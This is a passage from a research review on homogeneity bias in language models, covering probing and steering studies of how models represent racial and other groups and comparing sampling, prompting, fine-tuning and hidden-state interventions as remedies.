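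The probe also failed to identify which groups were more likely to give a particular answer. On each question, Robbani compared the predicted order of the groups with the real order. The correlation was between −0.05 and 0.07 for the probe and between 0.06 and 0.11 for the model's own answers. A perfect method would have scored at least 0.81, given the sampling error in the surveys. The model's map therefore matches real opinion when averaged over hundreds of questions, but it barely predicts which groups will favor which answer on a single question.

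Robbani measured differences between groups, not how much a group's members differ from one another. But some of the groups, such as Black Democrats and Black Republicans, are parts of a larger one, so the same data could show whether the model places Black subgroups closer together than White subgroups, and whether the subgroups' real opinions are closer too. The study instead reports a single score for all race-and-party groups together. The patching experiments cover only Mistral-7B, so other models may use more or less of the information they store.

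### Differences behind equal decisions

A model can also store racial differences that don't appear in its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and White Americans in the other. The model approved 27.1% of applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% with White-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, and in those it favored each group about equally often.

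The names did affect the model's hidden states. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the hidden state for each application with a White-associated name from that of its paired application, then averaged the differences. The length of this average difference grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last.

The researchers next steered the model with multiples of this average difference. They took 32 applications with White-associated names that the model had approved and pushed them towards the Black-associated ones. In layers 18 to 24, at 40 times the average difference, the model rejected almost all of them.

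In the opposite direction, steering rejected applications with Black-associated names towards White-associated ones rarely led to approval. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, steering had more effect on applications with Black-associated names, and in Llama-3.1-8B it produced no reliable changes. So even if models commonly store such a difference, its effect on decisions depends on the model.

Steering Gemma's later layers didn't change its decisions, even though the stored difference was largest there. But when the researchers added the difference from a late layer at layer 24, it reversed every approval at only ten times its normal size. This fits the idea that the late layers still contain relevant information that the model no longer acts on. However, the late-layer difference is much larger, so a smaller multiple may have been enough simply because of its size.

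Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group to check whether any change of name would have the same effect. The average differences were much smaller, and steering with them changed far fewer decisions. This suggests that the model stores something about race, not just about individual names.

But the control doesn't show whether the direction of the push matters or only its size. If the researchers multiplied the smaller differences by the same factors, they also pushed the model less. A fairer comparison would first rescale all the differences to the same length.

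The pushes were also far larger than those in normal use. The average racial difference was about 1% of the size of a hidden state, so multiplying it by 40 changes the hidden state by about 40% of its size. The experiment shows that the model's decisions can respond to this information, but not that they normally do. Like Nayeem and Rafiei's steering of job candidates, the intervention moved a whole group's average without changing the differences among its members.

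### Race features spread across a model

*Tracing the Latent Threads* examined how three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters represent race. It focused on neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern to the hidden state with varying strength. The researchers trained probes to recognise race from text, looked for neurons whose patterns pointed in the same direction as the probes, and checked which words each neuron made more likely.

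They found many such neurons, which represent different aspects of race. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron linked to Asian identity promotes words such as "China" and "Beijing", and another promotes Chinese surnames. A neuron in Qwen2.5-7B linked to Black identity promotes "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation".

The researchers found several of the same neurons using two very different sets of text, one of toxic statements about minorities and one of hospital notes. They take this as a sign that models reuse the same features across tasks, sometimes where race is irrelevant. That is plausible, but they tested the effect of changing the neurons on only one task.

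In that task, the models guessed a patient's race from a hospital note that contained only indirect clues, such as the patient's language or country of origin. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Many of the White patients spoke Russian. The researchers then forced groups of neurons to work against the answer each model had wrongly favoured.

Changing the neurons tied to explicit racial labels corrected all of the targeted errors in Qwen2.5-7B, about 80% in Llama and 75% in Mistral-7B. Changing the neurons tied to indirect clues, such as countries and languages, worked less well. Stronger interventions made the models unreliable. At the strongest setting, 63% of Qwen's answers named none of the available races.

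The corrections may not mean that the models understood the patients better. In every targeted error, a model had assigned a White patient to one particular wrong group. Suppressing the neurons for "Asian" may simply have stopped Qwen and Llama from giving that answer, which would also make them misclassify Asian patients. The samples were also small outside Llama, with 27 such errors in Qwen and 16 in Mistral.

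These neurons affect which group a model assigns someone to. The study therefore shows that race features can affect output, but it doesn't show that a lack of detail within a racial group does.

### What later training contributes

A base model has only learned to predict text. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on pairs of answers where people or other models rated one above the other.

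Liu asked Qwen3-14B each question ten times before post-training and ten times after. All ten answers fell into one cluster for 1.0% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after. In another family of models, Liu could measure the change at each stage.

| Stage | Questions with only one cluster of answers | Average token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 1.175 |
| After training on example answers | 1.5% | 1.055 |
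| After training on preferences | 4.0% | 0.776 |

Most of the narrowing came from preference training. How much narrowing occurs depends on how developers do that training, since a third model family ended up with one cluster on only 0.5% of questions.

These questions test general knowledge, so they can't show whether post-training narrows stories about minorities more than stories about majorities. If post-training reduced variety by the same proportion for every group, it couldn't create a gap between them. It could still widen an existing gap, even if it treated every group the same way.

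Suppose a base model gives the characters in its stories one of two professions. The split is 60% and 40% for one group, and 80% and 20% for another. If post-training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the first group's split becomes 69% and 31%, and the second's becomes 94% and 6%. The chance that characters in two stories about the same group have different professions falls from 0.48 to 0.43 for the first group, but from 0.32 to 0.11 for the second. The gap between the groups doubles, although post-training applied the same rule to both.

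Some evidence suggests that models neglect group identity even before post-training. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that Llama-3.1-8B already underused race at that stage. In Robbani's main experiments, a base model's answers also hardly changed with the group it represented. Changing the identity shifted the answers by 3.2% of the error in the base model and 3.9% in an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. The instruction-tuned version was more often right about which way the groups differed, but its overall error was 0.66, up from 0.37.

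Training a model to imitate people didn't help much either. Robbani tested a version of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained on 10 billion tokens of human behaviour, and found that neither its internal map nor its answers had changed much.

To find out whether post-training causes homogeneity bias, researchers would need to collect stories about several groups from a base model and its post-trained version, then compare how much variety each group loses. Some tasks don't allow a comparison with the base model. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the base version of Gemma approved every mortgage application, so they couldn't use it to learn whether post-training had made the model's decisions fair.

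### Whether stereotyping and uniformity are the same thing

Stereotyped output and uniform output are different problems, though the causal claim often combines them. A model can use a stereotype to describe a group while still varying its members, and it can make the members alike without using a familiar stereotype.

*Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) distinguishes two components of stereotypes. Direction is whether a stereotype is favourable or unfavourable on a quality, such as whether it portrays a group as competent or incompetent. Representativeness is how much of the stereotype concerns that quality. If a model describes women as "smart", "assertive" and "warm", it rates them highly on both competence and warmth, but competence is more representative because two of the three words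 concern it.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to list 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each of many social groups, then used dictionaries to identify words about warmth and competence. Direction (how warm or competent the words made a group seem) explained only 5% of the variation in representativeness (how many of the words were about that trait) for warmth and 6% for competence. For example, GPT-3.5 described engineers and musicians as about equally competent, but used more words about competence for engineers.

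Direction (how favourable the words were) and the share of words about a trait were more closely related when the prompts gave surnames instead of group labels. Direction then explained 37% of the variation in that share for warmth and 27% for competence. Even so, some groups differed on only one of the two measures. Descriptions of competence were similarly favourable for Hispanic and White surnames (0.93 and 0.88 on a scale from −1 to 1), but 43% of the words for White surnames were about competence, compared with 31% for Hispanic surnames. The comparison of group labels left out Black Americans because GPT-3.5 returned only warnings for that category.

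Neither measure shows how much a model's descriptions of a group's members differ from each other. If 31% of a model's words about Hispanic Americans concern competence, it might describe every Hispanic American in the same words, or describe one mostly as an engineer and another mostly as a good friend.

A stereotype can even make stories more varied. In the original ChatGPT study, 42% of texts about African Americans were mainly about hardship, compared with 4% of texts about White Americans. The chance that one of two random texts is about hardship and the other isn't is

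$$2p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of texts about hardship. That gives 0.49 for African Americans and 0.08 for White Americans. On this one point, ChatGPT stereotyped African Americans more and also varied its stories about them more. A stereotype that appears in most stories has the opposite effect, because the chance that two stories differ falls once $p$ passes one half.

This fits Park and Judd's finding that people's belief in a stereotype seemed unrelated to how varied they thought the group was. It also means that stereotyping and uniformity may have different causes. If changing a model's hidden states reduces a stereotype, that doesn't show that a lack of stored detail caused the model's uniform stories.

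### Changing how far apart members are

The most direct test would change how far apart a model's representations of a group's members are while keeping their average the same. The interventions in Robbani, Tripathy and Buckmann, Nayeem and Rafiei, and *Tracing the Latent Threads* instead replace one group's information with another's, push hidden states in a chosen direction or suppress particular neurons.

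Researchers could give a model descriptions of a hundred different members of a group and record the hidden state $h_i$ for each. They would then calculate the group's average, $\bar{h}$, and replace each hidden state with

$$h_i'=\bar{h}+s\,(h_i-\bar{h})$$

If $s$ is one half, every member moves halfway towards the average. For example, the four lists (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5) become (3, 3.5), (3.5, 3), (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 4). Their average is still (3, 3), but their distances from it have halved. If $s$ is 2, the distances double.

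Suppose a model's hidden states for Hispanic Americans are closer together than those for White Americans. Researchers could move the hidden states for White Americans closer together until both groups have the same spread, then ask the model for a story about each person. If the stories about White Americans become as uniform as those about Hispanic Americans, a small spread is enough to produce the bias. If they stay as varied as before, the spread in the part of the model the researchers changed probably isn't the cause.

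The experiment would need to change the hidden states at every token that describes the person, and probably in several layers. Otherwise the model could recover the missing detail from an earlier token. It would also need a control that disturbs the hidden states by the same amount without compressing them, since any large disturbance might change the stories.

Squeezing a varied group is a clearer test than stretching a uniform one. Stretching can't add information the model never stored, and it would also enlarge meaningless differences, such as how people spell their names. It may also push hidden states outside the range the model can handle. When Robbani made patches five times stronger, the answers became less accurate in all three sets of groups tested. If stretching didn't make the stories more varied, the reason could be that the spread doesn't affect the output or that the model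 had no useful detail to enlarge.

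## Whether changing the model works better than changing prompts and sampling

A remedy can work even if nobody knows what causes the bias. Researchers have tried making a model's output more random, rewording its prompts, retraining it and editing its hidden states. The results are hard to compare because most of the tests measured other things, such as whether a model treats Black and White job applicants equally, rather than variety within a group.

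### Sampling settings

The simplest fix is to make the model choose its words more randomly. A setting called temperature, $T$, changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token to

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures bring them closer together, and lower ones favour the most likely token. A related setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

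*Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* (Lee, 2025) varied temperature and top-p while GPT-4 wrote stories about people of different races and genders. At most settings, stories about Black Americans were more alike than those about White Americans, and stories about women were more alike than those about men. Raising the temperature could shrink the racial gap, but it affected the gender gap differently.

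A higher temperature can shrink the gap in variety between groups without improving what the model knows about either one. The model in the earlier example splits its characters between two professions, 60–40 in one group and 80–20 in the other. At a temperature of 2, the splits become 55–45 and 67–33. The chance that two characters from the same group have different professions rises from 0.48 to 0.49 in the first group and from 0.32 to 0.44 in the second. The gap shrinks by about two thirds, but it would shrink just as much if the 80–20 split were accurate.

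Extra randomness also does little for options that a model almost never picks. If one option has a probability of 99.9% and another 0.1%, a temperature of 1.5 raises the second to only about 1%. *B-score* (2025) similarly found that GPT-4o, when asked repeatedly for a digit, still chose 7 about 40% of the time at a temperature of 1.5, although an even spread would give 10%.

Raising the temperature barely increases the variation in simulated survey answers either. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), raising a GPT model's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the standard deviation of three survey scores by only 1% to 6%. Those figures pool all the simulated respondents, so they don't show whether answers within any particular group became more varied.

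### Prompts that ask for variety

Sampling may have so little effect because post-training has already narrowed the model's preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this narrowing to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate answers to prefer familiar text. A model trained on their ratings then favours typical answers. *PRISM* (2026) also notes that post-training data, a model's learned weights and the way it samples can all reduce diversity.

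Verbalized Sampling is meant to get around this by asking the model for the alternatives directly. A user might ask for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, reported that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did.

The probabilities may contribute little to that gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that simply asks for many answers. The table shows coverage, which measures how many of the possible answers a model produces, with a limit of 100 answers.

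| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for many answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Asks for many answers with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the model write its answers in one list, so it can avoid repeating itself. *B-score* also found that keeping earlier answers in the conversation reduced bias more than using a high temperature did.

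None of these prompting tests compared social groups. The closest evidence comes from surveys. Chen and colleagues found that models matched real answers much better when they gave a probability for each option than when they gave a single answer. Asking for these probabilities can reveal variety that a model has learned but rarely shows, though it can't add variety the model never learned. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that telling a model to take a second identity into account made almost no difference.

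A prompt can supply the missing information, though. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared prompts that only describe a group with prompts that also include examples of its members' answers. The examples brought the predicted answers significantly closer to the group's real ones in every model except GPT-3.5, and they also helped human participants. On questions about interest in books, describing the group led models to stereotype it, and adding examples greatly reduced the stereotyping.

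That study measured how closely the predicted split of answers matched the real one. A close match requires both the right average and the right amount of disagreement within a group, so the improvement could come from either.

### Asking a model to explain its bias

Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, tried to reduce bias in a model's stories by using the model's own explanation of it. They asked three models for 24 stories about professionals in each of 25 occupational groups, and counted the characters' genders and ethnicities. They showed each model the result and asked it to explain the imbalance. Then they asked for new stories in equal proportions, using a prompt that included the explanation. They also tried a prompt that asked for equal proportions without the explanation.

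The table shows the share of occupational groups in which exactly half of the 24 characters were women.

| Model | No request for balance | Request for balance | Request with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

Compared with simply asking for balance, the explanation helped only Claude. The results were better for combinations of ethnicity and gender. In Llama's stories, the most overrepresented combination fell from 1.8 to 1.3 times its target share, and the most underrepresented rose from 0.6 to 0.85 times. But the prompt with the explanation, unlike the simpler one, also asked for equal numbers of men and women within each ethnicity. That request alone could have produced the improvement.

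Dimgba and colleagues measured who appears in the stories, not how varied the characters are. A batch could meet the target of three Hispanic women and three Hispanic men and still give all six the same personality. Asking for 24 stories at once also made them much shorter. A story requested on its own often ran to more than 800 words, while those in a batch were usually one to three sentences long, which leaves little room for detail about anyone. Other prompts that ask for a long list may have the same drawback.

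### Retraining a model

Retraining can add information to a model, but only if the new text contains it. Mentioning a group more often may not be enough to make the model represent it in more detail. When Zhou and colleagues trained BERT on extra sentences about 20 countries, it named those countries more often, but the researchers didn't test whether it represented them in more detail.

Another approach changes how a model learns from the text it already has. Training normally rewards a model only for predicting the correct token. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* describes a method that shares part of this reward among tokens with similar grammatical roles, so the model learns something about a rare verb each time it reads a common one.

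The researchers tested this on a small version of RoBERTa. The ordinary version was 9.8 percentage points better at identifying a grammatical sentence when that sentence contained the more frequent words. Sharing half of the reward reduced the difference to −0.2 points. The average cosine similarity between random tokens also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. Accuracy fell slightly, from 69.6% to 67.2%, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while scores on three other language tests changed little or rose slightly.

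The method moves rare tokens towards the average of those with the same grammatical role. It could lead a model to represent "Latisha" as a noun without adding any information about people called Latisha, and it might even make rare names more alike. Lower similarity between random tokens therefore doesn't mean that the model stores more about people with rare names. The researchers suspected that the method could reduce biases involving the names of women and people who aren't White, but they didn't test this.

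Fine-tuning on a group's own answers is more likely to add relevant detail. Suh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 records, each showing how one group answered one question. Fine-tuning on these records reduced the difference between models' answers and people's by up to 46% compared with other methods, and the improvement extended to surveys and groups not in the training data. Like the test of examples in prompts, this comparison measures the overall distribution of answers, not just their variety.

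Williams and colleagues found that a model's answers varied less than people's when it was given persona prompts, and often more than people's after it was fine-tuned on Reddit posts. For liberals and conservatives, however, even the fine-tuned model's answers varied less than people's. The fine-tuned model's answers were closer to people's than the original model's were for all ten subgroups, and closer than those from persona prompts for eight.

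Greater variance can be noise instead of detail. Suppose half of a group supports two policies and the other half opposes both. A model that answers each question at random would match the group's variance on each question but lose the link between the two answers. Only a quarter of its simulated respondents would support both policies, and half would support just one, which nobody in the real group does.

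Williams and colleagues ran a similar test on whole subgroups. For each pair of questions, they checked whether subgroups with higher average answers to one also had higher average answers to the other. They then compared these correlations in the simulated answers with those in real respondents' answers. The match was 0.09 for the fine-tuned model and 0.16 for persona prompts, while two random halves of the real respondents matched at 0.999.

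Fine-tuning produced more realistic answers to single questions but was slightly worse at reproducing how opinions relate to each other. Williams and colleagues suggest this may be because the fine-tuned model used a separate set of added weights for each subgroup, which could let the subgroups' answers diverge. But the test uses only each subgroup's average answers, so it can't show whether individual members hold realistic combinations of opinions.

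### Equal treatment and added detail

Some methods remove information about a person's group from a model instead of adding information about the group's members. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives every group the same average hidden state, so a linear probe cannot recover the group. It changes the hidden states as little as possible to do this.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied a related method to hiring decisions. The researchers found that prompts telling a model to avoid bias stopped working once they added realistic details to the hiring task. Where bias appeared, it always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. They then identified directions in the hidden states that were correlated with race and gender, and neutralised them while the model ran. This cut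 the bias to less than 1% in most cases and less than 2.5% in all of them, with little loss of performance.

This result strongly favors editing the model over prompting it, but it concerns equal treatment, which doesn't require any added detail. For example, suppose a model represents each applicant by two numbers, the first reflecting race and the second temperament. Erasure sets the first number to 2 for everyone and leaves the second unchanged.

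| | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Two White applicants | (1, 0), (1, 4) | (2, 0), (2, 4) |
| Two Black applicants | (3, 1.5), (3, 2.5) | (2, 1.5), (2, 2.5) |

If the model's hiring decisions depend only on the first number, it now treats all four applicants equally. But on the second number, the White applicants are still 4 apart and the Black applicants only 1 apart, so stories that use that number would still give the Black applicants more similar temperaments.

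Erasure can even remove detail. If the first number also distinguished Black Americans who grew up in Jamaica from those who grew up in Chicago, setting it to 2 for everyone would delete that difference too.

Adding detail to a model's representation of a group doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. A model could represent every Black applicant's career in as much detail as every White applicant's and still lower each Black applicant's score by the same amount. Karvonen and Marks found bias in favour of Black candidates, so unequal decisions don't reliably show which group a model represents in less detail.

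### Steering a model towards a dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), the most extensive comparison of steering with other remedies, tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on tweets in African American English. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room", although the second continues in the writer's dialect.

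To find a direction for steering, the researchers took 7,000 tweets and translated each into Standard American English. They subtracted the hidden state for the translation from the hidden state for the original and averaged the differences. They also corrupted the words that marked the dialect and restored the model's hidden states one layer at a time, to find the four layers where restoration did most to make it match the dialect. While the model ran, they changed the hidden state at each of these layers to

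$$h'=h+\beta w v$$

Here $v$ is the dialect direction, $w$ is the layer's weight and $\beta$ sets the overall strength.

The study compared steering with prompting, with a method that gives more weight to the preceding text, and with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Steering gave the best result on every measure of bias in all six models. When choosing between two continuations of a tweet in African American English, the unmodified models picked the one in the same dialect 30% to 44% of the time. LoRA raised this by 6 to 12 percentage points and steering by 18 to 24.

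Three native speakers also compared continuations for 200 tweets without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original in 10%, and were less likely to call the steered version exaggerated. The speakers belonged to the research team, but the blind comparison limits how much that could have influenced them.

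The side effects were mostly small. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 points. On Standard American English, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose by 19% for Phi-3 and by less than 5% for the other five models.

The size of the benefit may depend on the choice of tweets. Without steering, Gemma-3 picked the matching dialect 63% of the time in the study's main audit, but only 43% of the time in the test of remedies, which used different tweets. That difference is about as large as the effect of steering, but it doesn't undermine the ranking of the methods, because the researchers tested them all on the same tweets.

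The study measured a preference between dialects, not variety among the people who speak them. Steering of this kind can't directly increase that variety, because it adds the same list of numbers to every hidden state:

$$(h_i+\beta w v)-(h_j+\beta w v)=h_i-h_j$$

Steering doesn't change the distance between two speakers' hidden states in the layer where the researchers add the direction, but later layers could increase or reduce it. The researchers point out that African American English isn't uniform, and a single direction could push every speaker towards the same version of it.

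### Reading answers from inside the model

If a model already stores the right detail, researchers could read its hidden states instead of relying on its answers. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang did this for 22 demographic groups in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. They trained probes to predict how each group would split over the possible answers to a question. The probes' predictions matched real answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own answers did. The probes did about as well as fine-tuning, with nearly 300 times less computation.

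The knowledge appeared in the middle layers. Jahanparast and colleagues traced the gap to the last step, which converts the final hidden state into a probability for each token. If that is right, these models' poor answers come largely from how they use their knowledge, and giving them more detail about the groups would not fix the main problem.

The researchers also found features that became active for particular groups. Changing those features moved the model's answers closer to or further from a group's real answers, which is better evidence than a probe alone that the information can affect what a model says.

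Part of the probes' advantage may come from the real survey answers used to train them, as it did in Robbani's experiment. Robbani also notes that Jahanparast and colleagues compared each group only with its own real answers and did not test whether the model reproduces the distances between groups.

The measure depends on how divided a group is, so it is more relevant to granularity than a test of equal treatment would be. But the improvement is measured across all 22 groups combined. It would support the idea that models hide detail about minorities in particular only if the probes improved predictions more for minorities than for majorities.

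*Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) used probes, which read a model's hidden states, to forecast voting in six national elections. Across seven models and more than 24 million configurations, the probes were only sometimes more effective than the models' own answers.

### When internal changes fail

Removing group information had almost no effect in a direct comparison by Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*). They showed three models two versions of each picture of a worker, differing only in the worker's gender, and asked them to choose between two occupations, such as lawyer and legal secretary. The bias score reflects how much the choice changed with gender.

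| Method | Bias, LLaVA-1.5 | Bias, Qwen3-VL | Bias, InternVL2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 23.2 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 74.1% |
| Ask the model to remove bias from its answer | 24.4 | 13.8 | 18.9 | 73.7% |
| Ask the model to identify possible bias first | 13.6 | 7.4 | 14.2 | 69.2% |
| Erase gender from the image's representation | 22.4 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 73.7% |
| Xiao and colleagues' combined method | 7.9 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 74.6% |

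Asking the model to identify possible bias before answering worked much better than erasure in two of the three models. It also made the models less accurate. On a general test of image understanding, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy dropped from 62.9% to 48.8%. The prompt sometimes made a model reject a correct answer because the answer fitted a stereotype. In one example, the model's probability for the correct answer, "legal secretary", fell from 94% to 16%.

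The combined method changes both the hidden states and the way the model chooses its words. For a picture of a woman, it steers the image's representation towards that of a man, finds the layer where the two versions lead to the most different predictions, and blends those predictions. It is therefore neither a purely internal nor a purely output-level fix. It has to process an extra version of the image for each additional group.

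Blending improves the model's test score by making its answers about men and women more alike, but it doesn't make the model's descriptions of different women more varied.

Karvonen and Marks obtained much better results from removing group information, possibly because they intervened at a different point. Erasing gender from the image's representation may leave other clues that the language model can use to infer it. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison can't show whether the point of intervention explains the better results.

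Steering can fail too. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied how models respond to writing styles more common among women, such as hedging with "maybe" or "I think". Requests in that style led to less formal and less sophisticated emails and job applications. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe recognised the style with 98.8% accuracy.

Steering along the probe's direction changed how much the model hedged, but the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the model's representation of this style is entangled with features it needs to write coherently. Steering may have been less reliable than in the dialect study because their model is much smaller than the six used there, or because they steered a single layer instead of spreading the change over four. This experiment also concerned the user's writing style,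 not how varied the model's characters are.

A broader objection is that bias inside a model may reveal little about bias in its behavior. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, trained hundreds of models and compared the stereotypes in their word embeddings with their bias on two tasks, detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to. They found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages, so reducing the bias score of the embeddings does not guarantee fairer results.

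Newer work supports that warning for hidden states too. Xiao and colleagues say the same mismatch is a likely reason erasure has limited effects. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, the racial difference was largest in the late layers, where steering didn't change the decisions. Robbani's most accurate maps of public opinion weren't the ones that most clearly affected the model's answers.

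Internal changes could still work despite these findings. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether one measurement predicts another, while steering experiments directly test whether a change inside the model alters its output. The dialect study chose layers by their effect on the model's preferences rather than by how clearly they encoded dialect, which may partly explain its success. A study of granularity would also need to choose layers by their effect, because a small spread in the hidden states for Hispanic Americans wouldn't be enough to identify which layer to change.

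### The fixes compared

Changing the model internally worked better than changing prompts in the studies of hiring and dialect, but neither study measured variety within groups. The table shows what researchers measured for each fix. "Partly" means they compared the distribution of a group's answers with the real distribution, which depends on both the average answer and how much the answers vary.

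| Fix | What it changes | Within-group variety measured? | Result | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | Sampling | Yes | Homogeneity bias remained at most settings | High temperatures can make text worse |
| Verbalized Sampling | Prompt and sampling | No, only variety in general | Similar to asking for many answers, or worse | The model must write several answers to get one |
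| Examples of a group's real answers | Prompt | Partly | Closer to real answers than describing the group alone | Needs survey data |
| The model's explanation of its bias | Prompt | No, only which groups appear | Mixed for gender, better for gender and ethnicity combined | Several rounds of prompting and very short stories |
| Smoothed pretraining | Weights | No | Removed the advantage of frequent words on a grammar test | Requires training a new model |
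| Fine-tuning on survey answers | Weights | Partly | Up to 46% closer to real answers | Needs survey data and training |
| Fine-tuning on Reddit posts | Weights | Yes | More varied than with persona prompts, often too varied | Needs text from each group |
| Neutralising race and gender | Hidden states | No, only equal treatment | Bias in hiring usually below 1% | May delete real differences within a group |
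| Steering towards African American English | Hidden states | No, only dialect preference | Better than prompts and LoRA in six models | Needs paired texts, and made one model worse at standard English |
| Steering combined with blended predictions | Hidden states and token probabilities | No, only equal treatment | Lowest gender bias in three vision-language models | Extra computation for every group |
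| Probes that replace the model's answers | Nothing in the model itself | Partly | 52% to 66% closer to real answers | Needs survey data, and can't write stories |
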